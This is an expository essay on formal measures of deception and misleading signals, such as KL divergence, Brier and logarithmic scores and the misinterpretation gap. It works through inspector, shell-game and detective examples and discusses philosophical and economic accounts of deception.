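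Some liars have good reason to move the receiver's beliefs only slightly. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2021) models agents who exchange opinions about one another's honesty while each tries to look honest. The agents detect lies largely by how much a message differs from what they already believe, so a lie that would move them a long way in one step is more likely to fail. Liars therefore keep track of what their victims think and send back a slightly altered version of it.

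A receiver who trusts the sender can also move very little. Suppose a buyer trusts the inspector completely but was already 99% sure that the machine was sound. A "pass" raises this to 99.9%, a movement of 0.009 bits, which is less than the 0.011 bits of the sceptical buyer who started at even odds. Low movement is therefore a reliable sign of scepticism only if the receivers being compared have the same prior, as they do in the simulations by Alon and colleagues. For Aitchison and colleagues, it is an advantage that well-informed receivers move little, because their bonus then gives agents no reason to waste effort on players who already know their role.

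With two states, looking at the odds is a simple way to separate trust from prior opinion. Both trusting buyers multiply their odds on "sound" by nine, one going from 1:1 to 9:1 and the other from 99:1 to 891:1. The sceptic multiplies them by 9/7, or about 1.3. This factor depends only on the policy the buyer assumes. It seems a better measure of credence than belief movement whenever priors differ, although with more than two states, describing one message takes several such factors.

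### Three comparisons of beliefs

A "KL divergence between beliefs" can refer to any of three comparisons, which answer different questions. Comparing the receiver's posterior with their prior measures how far the message moved their beliefs, and so how much influence it had.

Comparing the posterior that the actual policy warrants with the one the receiver holds gives the *belief error*, D(warranted‖held). It shows how badly the receiver has misjudged the evidence. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* has a name for someone liable to this, a "biased decoder", meaning a receiver who may have inaccurate beliefs about the information environment. For the trusting buyer after a "pass", the results are:

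| Inspector | Warranted probability of "sound" | Held probability | Belief movement | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Lenient | 0.5625 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.550 bits |
| Passes everything | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.737 bits |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 2.536 bits |

Belief error ranks the inspectors in the order most people would, but unlike belief movement, it can't be measured without knowing the actual policy.

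The remaining comparison is between the sender's belief and the receiver's. Aitchison and colleagues mention earlier work in which a planner deceives by choosing actions that maximise the difference between the two. This comparison helps separate deceit from honest error. If the lenient inspector knows that a machine is faulty and passes it anyway, D(sender‖receiver) is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. If the careful inspector passes the same machine by mistake, sure that it is sound, the divergence is only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. The buyer is equally wrong in both cases, but in the second the inspector shares the mistake. A large difference does not establish deceit alone, since the sender usually knows more than the receiver before sending any message. Only the increase in divergence counts against the lenient inspector, because it was already 1 bit before the inspector spoke.

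### Why KL divergence

*Total variation* and *Jensen-Shannon divergence* are simpler ways to compare two beliefs. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. With two states, this equals the absolute change in either probability, which is 0.4 for the trusting buyer. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint, which is 0.147 bits for the same buyer. Both measures are symmetric and cannot exceed 1 (in bits, for Jensen-Shannon), whereas KL divergence is asymmetric and can be infinite.

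The best argument for KL divergence is that it adds up consistently over several pieces of news. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: it is never negative, it is zero for news that changes no beliefs, and its total over several pieces of news is the same on average whatever order someone reads them in. KL divergence is valid, but total variation is not, because it is a metric (a distance in the strict mathematical sense) and no metric is valid.

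Every valid measure has a partner that measures uncertainty, such that the average amount of information equals the average fall in uncertainty. It follows that reading two reports separately must yield the same average total as reading them together. Suppose two careful inspectors independently report on one machine, and the buyer trusts both. The expected movements are:

| Measure | One report at a time | Both at once |
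|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.742 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Total variation | 0.544 | 0.400 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.198 bits | 0.224 bits |

Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore fails as well. With either alternative, an investigator could change the measured influence of the reports by counting them as one message instead of two.

KL divergence and the squared distance between beliefs are both valid measures, but KL divergence is paired with entropy, and this pairing connects belief movement to the rest of information theory. A valid measure can still be unsuitable for some decisions. Frankel and Kamenica point out that someone who should act only when a probability is above 0.5 gains a lot from news that raises it from 0.49 to 0.9, but nothing from news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9. KL divergence is nearly the same in both cases. Weinberger (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Pragmatic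 Information*, ties KL divergence more closely to action by applying it only to a variable that informs a particular decision, but this would not remove the problem at the threshold.

Their definition also shows why a good measure of information can be a poor measure of deception. Under it, the value of news depends on the receiver's new beliefs, so a buyer fooled by the reversed inspector puts the same value on a "pass" as a buyer with an honest inspector.

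As with the two-headed coin, reversing the order of the arguments would make the movement infinite whenever a message left a buyer certain. In the usual order, the movement cannot exceed log₂(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the least likely state, so convincing someone of a one-in-a-thousand possibility moves them by at most 10 bits. Belief error has no such limit, and it is infinite for any receiver who is certain of something the evidence leaves open. One such buyer would make the average over many people infinite, so an investigator who needs an average may reasonably prefer to measure belief error with Jensen-Shannon divergence.

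## Measuring how far beliefs end up from the truth

To show whether a signal has left the receiver worse informed, a measure has to compare the receiver's probabilities with the actual state, both before and after the signal. Belief movement does not do this. Belief error comes closer, but it compares the receiver with someone who knows the sender's policy. When the careful inspector passes a faulty machine by mistake, the trusting buyer's belief error is zero, because 0.9 is the right probability to infer from that inspector's "pass". Belief error therefore does not count the signal as misleading, even though the buyer ends up 90% sure of something false.

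### Skyrms's definition and the shell game

In his 2010 book *Signals*, quoted by Fallis and Lewis, Skyrms says that a signal carries misinformation if it moves a probability "in the wrong direction", by lowering the probability of the true state or raising that of a false one. He reserves the word "deception" for misinformation that is systematic and that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Godfrey-Smith points out that accurate information has a matching definition, and that many signals carry both accurate information and misinformation.

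With two states, the definition works well. If a report lowers the probability of "sound", it raises that of "faulty" by the same amount, so the two conditions always agree. With three states they can disagree, as Fallis and Lewis show with a shell game. A performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you look under the third, which is empty. Your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You have learned one place where the ball is not, but one of the other two cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. On Skyrms's definition, the look therefore misinformed you. The same happens whenever evidence rules out one of three or more states and doesn't distinguish among the rest, since the remaining probabilities have to grow to add up to one.

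Skyrms's own example of deception has this structure. The sender uses one message in two of the three states and a different message in the third, and Skyrms calls the shared message a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith replies that the shared message is simply true, because it amounts to "state 1 or state 2", which is less than the sender knows but does not distort it. Fallis, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), similarly argues that such signals leave the receiver less informed than she could have been but do not mislead her.

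Fallis and Lewis also found that the definition behaves oddly when one signal follows another. Suppose the first of three states is true and each starts with a probability of 1/3. On Skyrms's definition, evidence that changes the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) misleads the receiver, because the second state gains. Evidence that reverses this change also counts as misleading, because the third state gains. The reversal lowers the probability of the true state as well, so the first verdict is the one that looks wrong. If the probabilities instead move from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), that step is misleading too, because the third state gains. Yet these two misleading steps together raise the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the probability of both false states.

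### Scoring the whole belief

Fallis and Lewis instead judge the whole set of probabilities at once, and count a signal as misleading if and only if it makes them less accurate overall. They do not commit to one measure of accuracy, because all the measures that formal epistemologists have proposed agree about the shell game and the sequence of shifts.

KL divergence supplies one such measure. Treat the truth as a probability distribution that gives 1 to the actual state and 0 to all the others. Every term of the divergence except the one for the actual state then disappears:

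D(truth‖belief) = 1 × log₂ (1/q(true state)) = −log₂ q(true state).

The divergence D(truth‖belief) is the logarithmic score with its sign changed, so larger numbers mean a worse belief. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a signal with content ⟨0.2, 0.5, 0.3⟩ when the second state is true. That content is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit from the truth. The opposite order, D(belief‖truth), would be useless here because it is infinite for anyone less than certain of the truth.

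Fallis and Lewis note that adopting this score would keep only one half of Skyrms's definition: a signal would be misleading exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. The amount by which a signal improves or worsens the score is the true state's entry in Skyrms's vector, which Aitchison and colleagues also used as the basis for their agents' bonus.

The main alternative is the **Brier score**, which Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) call the most popular measure of inaccuracy in the philosophical literature. It adds up the squared differences between the probability of each state and its truth value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. The trusting buyer starts with a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. After a "pass", this falls to 0.02 if the machine is sound or rises to 1.62 if it is faulty. The Brier penalty never exceeds 2, even for someone certain of a falsehood,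 whereas the logarithmic penalty is then infinite.

Like the logarithmic score, the Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that people always expect their own probabilities to score better than any others. Lewis and Fallis explain in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that a measure of inaccuracy needs this property because people could otherwise expect to become more accurate by changing their minds when they had learnt nothing new. For example, if the penalty were just one minus the probability of the true state, a buyer who was 60% sure that a machine was sound would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but could lower this to 0.4 by becoming certain that it was sound.

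With only two states, the logarithmic and Brier scores always agree about whether a signal is misleading, since both depend only on the probability of the true state. They can disagree when there are three or more states, because the Brier score also depends on how the receiver spreads the remaining probability over the false states. It penalises concentrating that probability on one of them.

### A lie that raises the probability of the truth

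A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a case where the result depends on the choice of score. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Walking towards the object is best, walking directly away from it is worst, and the other two directions are in between. The searcher meets a witness who knows where the object is. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and tell the truth. The other third want to hinder and name the opposite direction. The searcher knows these proportions but cannot tell which kind of witness this is.

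Suppose the object is in the north and a hinderer says "south". A witness would say this only to help when the object was in the south, or to hinder when it was in the north. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "south" is

(1/4 × 2/3) / (1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 2/3,

and the probability of "north" is 1/3. East and west drop to zero. The searcher sets off south, which is the worst possible choice and the one the witness wanted.

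Yet the probability of the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. The logarithmic score therefore improves from −2 to −1.585, which implies that the witness has not misled anyone. But the Brier penalty rises from 0.75 to (2/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.889, which implies the opposite. The comment presents the case as an objection to the essay, which uses the logarithm of the true state's probability. People act on all of their probabilities, and here the increased probability of "south" determines what the searcher does.

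The lie gives the searcher two pieces of information. The first, that the object is not in the east or the west, is true and gains the searcher 1 bit. The second, that south is twice as likely as north, is false and loses 0.585 bits. The net gain on the logarithmic score is therefore 0.415 bits. On the Brier score, the true part lowers the penalty from 0.75 to 0.5, but the false part then raises it to 0.889. If the witness had first said "north or south" and then added "south", the second remark would be misleading by both scores.

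Whether the lie is misleading also depends on the proportion of hinderers. If they are fewer than 25% of witnesses, the lie is misleading by both scores. If they are between about 39% and 50%, it is misleading by neither, because the searcher hardly trusts the direction and gains more from eliminating east and west. The scores disagree only between 25% and about 39%, a range that includes the one-third used in the example.

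### Clearing a suspect

The Brier score can get worse when someone rules out a false possibility, even though the witness case makes it look like the better measure of misleadingness. Lewis and Fallis imagine a detective with three suspects. Tom is guilty, but the detective gives Tom, Dick and Harry probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. New evidence then clears Harry but has no bearing on the other two. The probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0, and the Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.13. By this score, someone who truthfully told the detective about Harry's alibi would have misled them.

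Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score does not really measure inaccuracy. They propose a principle called *Elimination*, under which ruling out a false state, while leaving the others in the same proportions, always makes someone more accurate unless they give the truth a probability of zero. Their main argument is that science often progresses by eliminating false hypotheses. Suppose a detective's suspects are the culprit and ten innocent people, and the detective thinks each innocent person is three times as likely to be guilty as the culprit. As the detective clears nine of the innocent suspects, one at a time, the Brier penalty rises from 1.03 to 1.13. It falls to zero only when the tenth is cleared.

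The *spherical score* is another strictly proper measure. Its penalty is 1 − q(true state)/√(Σ q(s)²). Like the logarithmic score, it satisfies Elimination. The penalties before and after each message are as follows.

| Message | Logarithmic (bits) | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third cup is empty | 1.585 → 1 | 0.667 → 0.5 | 0.423 → 0.293 |
| Harry has an alibi | 2.807 → 2 | 1.102 → 1.125 | 0.771 → 0.684 |
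| A hinderer says "south" | 2 → 1.585 | 0.75 → 0.889 | 0.5 → 0.553 |

Under the spherical score, only the hinderer is misleading, which is probably the most intuitive answer in all three cases. This result is not a strong enough reason to replace the logarithmic score everywhere, because the spherical score has no comparable connection to entropy and KL divergence. But the result shows that someone can reject the Brier score because of the alibi and still count the hinderer's lie as misleading.

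Even the logarithmic and spherical scores satisfy Elimination only when the states are rival answers to one question. Lewis and Fallis also tried versions that score each state separately, as a true-or-false proposition, and add up the results. Suppose Tom is guilty, and the detective's probability for him rises from 1/13 to 1/7, while those for the other two suspects go from 6/13 each to 6/7 and 0. This version of the logarithmic penalty rises from 5.49 to 5.61 bits, even though the detective has correctly ruled out a suspect. An investigator who asks people for a separate probability for each suspect therefore has to be careful about how to combine the answers.

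### Whether the alibi misleads

Some philosophers defend the Brier score's result. According to Lewis and Fallis, Dunn argues that the detective does become less accurate, because more of the probability is now on a single false suspect. Lewis and Fallis reply that this concentration can matter, but that the rise in Tom's probability outweighs it here.

This reply is harder to accept with more extreme numbers. If the detective starts with probabilities of (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) for Tom, Dick and Harry, Harry's alibi changes them to about (0.002, 0.998, 0). Tom's probability has risen by a tenth of a percentage point, and the detective is nearly certain that Dick did it. Lewis and Fallis accept that it may seem absurd to call this progress, but they think ratios are the right way to compare the changes. Both surviving probabilities have almost doubled, because the alibi is equally likely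 whether Tom or Dick is guilty. This seems right for judging a speaker. The detective was already badly wrong about Tom before hearing the alibi, which contributed nothing to that mistake. A friend of Tom's who volunteered the alibi in the hope of getting Dick arrested would be exploiting an error the detective had already made.

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions the reliance on ratios. He agrees that evidence should improve someone's beliefs if it favours the truth over every falsehood, but he shows that the Brier score can satisfy a version of this principle that measures the impact of evidence differently. In the original case, the probabilities of Tom and Dick both grow by a factor of 7/4, so the alibi appears to favour neither. But the odds on Tom double, from 1:6 to 1:3, while the odds on Dick quadruple, from 3:4 to 3:1, so someone who measures impact by odds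 could say that the alibi favoured Dick.

The dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* covers two sets of conditions that single out the Brier score, and other sets that allow a much wider class of strictly proper scores.

In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn separately objects that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, which none of the scores in the table takes into account. If the hinderers had named a direction at right angles to the true one, so that the searcher gave "east" a probability of 2/3 and "north" 1/3, all three penalties would be the same as before, although the searcher would go less far astray. Dunn recommends weighted scores that can reflect such differences.

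One way to do this for the compass is to apply the Brier score to two yes-or-no questions: whether the object is in the north or east, and whether it is in the north or west. "South" gets both wrong, while "east" gets only one wrong. If we count only the squared error on each "yes", the searcher's penalty starts at 0.5, rises to 0.889 after the lie that points south, and falls to 0.444 after the lie that points east. Lewis and Fallis do not dispute that closeness to the truth matters, but they treat it as a different quantity from accuracy.

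### How finely to divide the states

Another comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* raises a difficulty that no choice of score removes. Suppose 2% of people are evil liars. The other 98% tell the truth, and half of them are good and half evil. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger, an evil liar, says yes. The answer rules out the truthful evil people, so you are now 96% sure the stranger is good.

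Whether the answer is misleading depends on which states you distinguish. If you distinguish all three types, the probability of the true one, "evil liar", rises from 2% to 3.9%. The logarithmic score improves by 0.97 bits, and the spherical score also improves because this is a pure case of elimination. But if you only distinguish good people from evil ones, the probability of the true state, "evil", falls from 51% to 3.9%, and the logarithmic score worsens by 3.70 bits.

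A measure of misleadingness therefore needs a list of states as well as a score. In this example the shorter list seems more natural, because you are deciding whether to befriend the stranger, and the difference between two kinds of evil person hardly affects that decision. In other cases the choice is less clear, and someone defending the sender can sometimes make a misleading signal look harmless by adding a state such as "the sender is lying" to the list.

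### Misinformation that the sender expects

All the measures so far count an honest mistake as misleading. When the careful inspector passes a faulty machine by accident, the trusting buyer's accuracy falls as much as when the lenient inspector passes one on purpose. An account of deception has to separate these cases. LessWrong's *Deception*, an index page on a discussion forum, does so by defining deception as sharing information in a way that intentionally misleads. Mariven, in a post that the page dates to 20 January 2026, instead defines deception as misinformation that the sender expects to cause.

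Mariven starts from the divergence between the sender's beliefs and the receiver's. Write p(s) for the sender's probability for state s, q(s) for the receiver's probability before the message, and q′(s) for the receiver's probability after it. The sender may be unsure what the receiver thinks, so E stands for an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the sender finds them. The sender deceives the receiver if

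E[D(p‖q′)] > E[D(p‖q)].

In other words, the sender expects the message to increase the difference between them. Each divergence is Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) minus Σ p(s) log₂ q(s), with q′ in place of q after the message. The first sum contains only the sender's own beliefs, which the message does not change, so it cancels. This leaves

E[Σ p(s) log₂ (1/q′(s))] > E[Σ p(s) log₂ (1/q(s))].

The logarithmic penalty, log₂(1/q(s)), is also called the *surprisal* of s, and it measures how surprised the receiver would be to learn that s was true. Mariven therefore restates the criterion to say that a sender deceives a receiver if the sender expects the message to increase the receiver's surprise at learning the truth, as the sender understands it.

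The divergence and surprise versions are equivalent only if the sender regards the receiver's beliefs as independent of the true state. In Mariven's example of a case where the two are dependent, a patient describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist and expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis. The patient knows no cardiology and has no particular reason to believe that diagnosis, so the message will increase the difference between their beliefs. But the patient also expects the diagnosis to depend on what is actually wrong.

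Suppose there are two possible conditions. The patient and the cardiologist both start at even odds, and the patient expects the cardiologist to end up 90% sure of one condition and to be right nine times out of ten. The expected divergence rises from 0 to 0.737 bits, so the patient is a deceiver under the divergence version. But the expected surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the patient is not a deceiver under the surprise version. Only the surprise version can be right, which is why Mariven prefers it.

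The surprise version also does not count honest error as deception. A careful inspector who passes a faulty machine, sure that it is sound, expects the report to make the buyer less surprised by the truth. The inspector has therefore not deceived the buyer, even though the report is misleading.

Under this criterion, an inspector who is unsure can deceive the buyer with a sincere report. After a "pass", the trusting buyer's surprisal is 0.152 bits if the machine is sound and 3.32 bits if it is faulty. If an inspector passes a machine that they think is 70% likely to be sound, they should expect the buyer's surprisal to be 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.10 bits, which is more than the 1 bit the buyer started with. The "pass" makes the buyer 90% sure that the machine is sound, so the inspector would expect the buyer to be more accurate with no report at all. With this buyer, an inspector has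 to be at least 73% sure that a machine is sound for a "pass" not to count as deception. Whether that is too harsh depends on whether the inspector could have expressed the doubt or had to choose between "pass" and "fail".

The criterion does not depend on whether a message is literally true. Mariven gives the example of people who avoid an invitation by exaggerating a minor chore without saying anything false. Deception can also take the form of a double bluff, as when an inspector who knows that a buyer believes the opposite of every report deceives the buyer by truthfully reporting that a machine is sound. Sobel likewise holds that deception, unlike lying, requires a model of how the audience interprets messages.

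The criterion depends on what the sender expects, so it also covers failed attempts. If an inspector wrongly believes a machine is faulty but passes it anyway, the buyer ends up better informed, yet the inspector still meets the criterion. We would normally say that this inspector *tried* to deceive the buyer, because "deceive" usually implies success. One could instead require both that the sender expects the message to make the receiver less accurate and that it does.

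The logarithm causes a further difficulty. The hindering witness knows that the object is in the north and that one witness in three lies, and so can work out that saying "south" will raise the searcher's probability for "north" from 1/4 to 1/3. The witness therefore expects the searcher's surprisal to fall. On Mariven's criterion, this witness has not deceived anyone, despite lying, sending the searcher the wrong way and understanding exactly what will happen. A witness who told the same lie with the same result, but had overestimated the searcher's trust, would be a deceiver. If the Brier or spherical penalty replaced the surprisal, both witnesses would count as deceivers, while the patient and the inspector who made an honest mistake still would not.

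## Measuring the gap between the assumed and the actual policy

A "pass" from the lenient inspector misleads the trusting buyer because the buyer is wrong about how the inspector behaves. Scoring rules measure the damage to the buyer's beliefs, and the *misinterpretation gap* measures the mistake behind it. Write σ(m|s) for the actual policy, as before, and τ(m|s) for the policy the receiver assumes. The gap is the KL divergence between the two in each state, averaged over the states:

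gap = Σ P(s) Σ σ(m|s) log₂ (σ(m|s)/τ(m|s)),

where the outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the messages. Alon and colleagues use this bird's-eye view to quantify how effective a deception is, and regard mutual information as a measure of mere hiding.

### Why the receiver's model matters

David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that free information never makes someone who interprets it correctly worse off on average, as the economist Luca Braghieri recalls in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*. A buyer who knows how lenient an inspector is will sometimes buy a faulty machine after a "pass", but has already allowed for that risk. So if a buyer with an accurate prior does worse over many machines by listening to the inspector than by ignoring the reports, the buyer must be misinterpreting them. This is the best argument for measuring deception by the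 errors in the receiver's model of the sender.

The gap also has sensible values in several cases that are difficult for the other measures. It is zero for the careful inspector, even when that inspector passes a faulty machine by mistake, and for a blank poker face that everyone at the table expects. If the machine is faulty, the gap is 3.32 bits for the silent seller whose buyer expects to hear of nine faults out of ten, even though the mutual information is zero.

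### Calculating the gap

The lenient inspector treats sound machines exactly as the buyer assumes, so the gap for those is zero. For faulty machines it is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.9) = 1.965 − 0.475 = 1.49 bits.

Since half of all machines are faulty, the average is 0.745 bits. The other inspectors compare as follows, for a buyer who takes each of them to be careful:

| Inspector | Gap for sound machines | Gap for faulty machines | Average |
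|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lenient | 0 bits | 1.490 bits | 0.745 bits |
| Passes everything | 0.152 bits | 3.322 bits | 1.737 bits |
| Reversed | 2.536 bits | 2.536 bits | 2.536 bits |

These numbers have a practical meaning. Suppose the buyer opens every machine after the inspection and compares its condition with the report. Each machine then supplies, on average, 0.745 bits of evidence that the inspector is lenient and not careful. A buyer who began by giving leniency one chance in a thousand would reach even odds after about 13 machines. (A buyer who never opens a machine sees only the part of the gap that shows up in the pass rate.)

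The actual policy comes first in the formula because the real inspector produces the evidence, so the average has to use the real frequencies. The opposite order would weight each report by how often the buyer expects it, which would give 0.573 bits for the lenient inspector. It would also give infinity for the inspector who passes everything, only because that inspector never sends a "fail" and the buyer expects some.

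Even in the correct order, the gap can be infinite, because a single message that the receiver thought impossible in the true state refutes the assumed policy. But an infinite gap reflects the receiver's certainty more than the size of the sender's departure from that policy. If an inspector passes one faulty machine in a thousand, the gap is infinite for a buyer who is sure that no faulty machine ever passes, but 0.0085 bits for a buyer who allows a one-in-a-million chance. When the assumed policy rules out a message in every state, Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after seeing it, and Braghieri lets the receiver believe anything.

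### Departing from common usage

A receiver who meets many senders may have no model of each one, only an impression of how people generally behave. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, builds a definition of deception on this, bringing in the population in which the signalling takes place. As Fallis and Lewis set out his account, a sender *misuses* a signal by sending it in a given state if two conditions hold:

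- The true state is more probable when the signal comes from this sender than when it comes from an average one.
- Some false state is more probable when the signal comes from an average sender than when it comes from this one.

A receiver who relies on the average will then assign too little probability to the truth and too much to some falsehood. If the sender also benefits, McWhirter counts the misuse as deception. An example is someone who says "I love you" without meaning it, when most people who say it do mean it.

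The lenient inspector misuses "pass" on a faulty machine if other inspectors are careful. Such a report leaves a 44% chance that the machine is faulty, against 10% when it comes from the average inspector. This depends on leniency being rare. If half of all inspectors are lenient and the buyer knows the average but cannot tell them apart, the gap for a lenient inspector's faulty machines falls from 1.49 bits to 0.27, and it falls to zero if they are all lenient. (Fallis and Lewis think deception can survive even then, which is a separate dispute.)

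They object that a sender can misuse a signal without misleading anyone. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the population uses a signal in a way that moves a receiver's probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sender uses the signal in the first two states but never in the third. When the rogue sends it in the first state, both of McWhirter's conditions hold, because the first state has a probability of 1/2 given that the signal comes from the rogue, against 2/5 for the population, and the third has 0 against 1/5. The rogue meets these conditions only because it uses the signal more informatively than the population does. The signal still raises the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/5, so it does not mislead the receiver.

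The same objection applies to the misinterpretation gap. Suppose the population always sends the signal in the first two states, but in the third sends it half the time and a second signal the other half. The rogue's gap is then 1 bit in the third state and a third of a bit on average, although the rogue leaves the receiver better informed in every state. A gap shows that the receiver has the wrong model, but not that the sender gains from it or that the receiver loses.

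In his dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter claims that his definition allows universal deception in equilibrium, which Kant had thought impossible. The two conditions do allow everyone to misuse a signal at once, if they misuse it in different ways. Suppose one inspector passes only sound machines, another passes only faulty ones, and buyers cannot tell the inspectors apart. Then every "pass" and every "fail" is a misuse. But after either signal, buyers still think the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so the inspectors do not seem to have misled anyone.

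### Coarse models of other people

Economists have asked why a receiver's model would stay wrong when experience could correct it. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) argues that people in complex environments face too many situations to collect enough evidence about each, so they are more likely to rely on aggregate statistics that lump situations together. He formalizes this idea as an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which people form their expectations from such statistics.

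Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, apply this approach to the manipulation of beliefs. Their players have coarse but correct knowledge of an opponent's strategy and reason from the simplest theory that fits it. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character when the situation explains it better.

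Suppose half of all inspectors are honest. The rest are crooks who report truthfully on nine cheap machines and then lie about the tenth, which is expensive. A buyer knows from past records that crooks lie in 10% of their reports, but not when. The simplest theory is that a crook has a 10% chance of lying about any machine.

An inspector makes nine truthful reports. The buyer believes a crook would do this with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and an honest inspector with certainty. The buyer's probability that the inspector is honest therefore rises to 1/(1 + 0.387) = 0.72, and the buyer expects the tenth report to be true with probability 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.97. In fact, the nine reports reveal nothing about whether the inspector is honest, because the machines were cheap and crooks also report truthfully on cheap machines. The tenth report has a 50% chance of being a lie.

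The crook's gap is only 0.15 bits for each cheap machine, but 3.32 bits for the expensive one. More records of the same kind will not close the gap unless the buyer sorts them by price, because the buyer's statistic is already correct.

People seem to fall for this tactic. In the game used in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), senders communicate over several periods, and one key period carries more weight than the others. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, and this earned more on average than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying showed no caution in the key period. These results do not fit the standard equilibrium, in which players know one another's strategies, but they do fit a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.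 This supports the coarse account in this game, though people might also fail to be cautious for simpler reasons, such as not thinking about the sender's motives at all.

### Reading a signal with the wrong key

Braghieri asks how much loss the receiver's mistake causes. His biased decoder may have the wrong prior, the wrong idea of how the sender encodes messages, or a faulty way of updating. The decoder acts on the resulting beliefs, but Braghieri evaluates the results using the true probabilities.

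In his example, a driver arrives at a German car park with two gates, one marked *Einfahrt* (entrance) and the other *Ausfahrt* (exit). The right-hand gate is the entrance in 80% of German car parks. The driver scores 1 for choosing the entrance and 0 for choosing the exit.

- A driver who knows the 80% figure and reads German scores 0.8 on average without the signs and 1 with them, so the signs are worth 0.2.
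- A British driver who wrongly thinks that the left-hand gate is the entrance 80% of the time scores 0.2 without the signs. If this driver reads German, the signs are worth 0.8, because they also correct the mistake about the gates.
- If the British driver is certain that *Ausfahrt* means "entrance", the score with the signs is 0, and they are worth −0.2.

The signs are perfectly informative in all three cases. The last driver's misinterpretation gap is infinite even though nobody has deceived this driver, so the gap alone cannot separate deception from misunderstanding. Braghieri calls such a case a misunderstanding because the sender did not expect anyone to misread the message. He reserves "deception" for a sender who deliberately and successfully makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate. If the sender expects a misreading but the receiver interprets the message correctly, Braghieri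 calls it thwarted deception.

Braghieri also extends mutual information to biased decoders. For a receiver with a correct prior and the logarithmic score, the information received is the mutual information minus the average belief error. For the trusting buyer and the lenient inspector, this is 0.047 − 0.467 = −0.42 bits, so the reports leave the buyer's beliefs less accurate on average than no reports would. (If the prior is wrong too, as with the British driver, the formula adds the divergence of that prior from the true one, since a message may correct it.)

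Whether this loss matters depends on the decision. If the buyer only has to guess "sound" or "faulty", the reports still raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead that buying a sound machine gains 1 and buying a faulty one loses 4. The buyer should then buy only when at least 80% sure that the machine is sound. Without reports, the buyer would buy nothing and break even, but the trusting buyer buys every machine that passes and loses an average of 0.95 per inspection.

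Braghieri proves a general result of this kind for two states and two messages. The messages cannot harm the receiver on average in any decision if the receiver knows which message favours which state and the receiver's beliefs move no further than the evidence warrants. If the beliefs move too far, the messages harm the receiver on average in at least one decision. A buyer who mistakes a careful inspector for a lenient one is merely too sceptical, so the inspector's messages cannot harm this buyer on average, even though the buyer's gap of 0.573 bits is not much below the trusting buyer's 0.745.

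### Settling on the closest wrong model

A receiver trying to learn the sender's policy may have only wrong candidates to choose from. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) explains Berk's 1966 theorem that, given enough independent observations, the learner becomes certain of whichever candidate has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, D(actual‖candidate).

The reason is that each observation changes the odds between two candidates, A and B, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After t observations, the logarithm of the odds on A has grown by about

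t × [D(actual‖B) − D(actual‖A)],

so even a slight advantage for A eventually overwhelms any prior. In Liang's example, a signal really takes the value "a" two thirds of the time. The learner considers only two possibilities, that the figure is four fifths or that it is one half. The divergences are 0.070 and 0.082 bits. After a thousand signals, the odds on "four fifths" have typically grown by a factor of about 2,700.

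This result also supports putting the actual policy first when measuring the gap, because the divergence in that order determines what people end up believing.

Suppose the buyer opens every machine but considers only two possibilities, that the inspector is careful or that the inspector passes everything. The first "fail" from the lenient inspector rules out the second possibility. From then on the buyer is certain that the inspector is careful, however many faulty machines pass. If the second candidate were instead an inspector who passes 99% of all machines, its gap from the lenient inspector's actual policy would be 0.665 bits, compared with 0.745 for the careful candidate, so the buyer would eventually settle on it. A sender can therefore keep a good reputation without behaving well, as long as its actual policy is closer to the flattering model than to any unflattering one the receiver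 considers.

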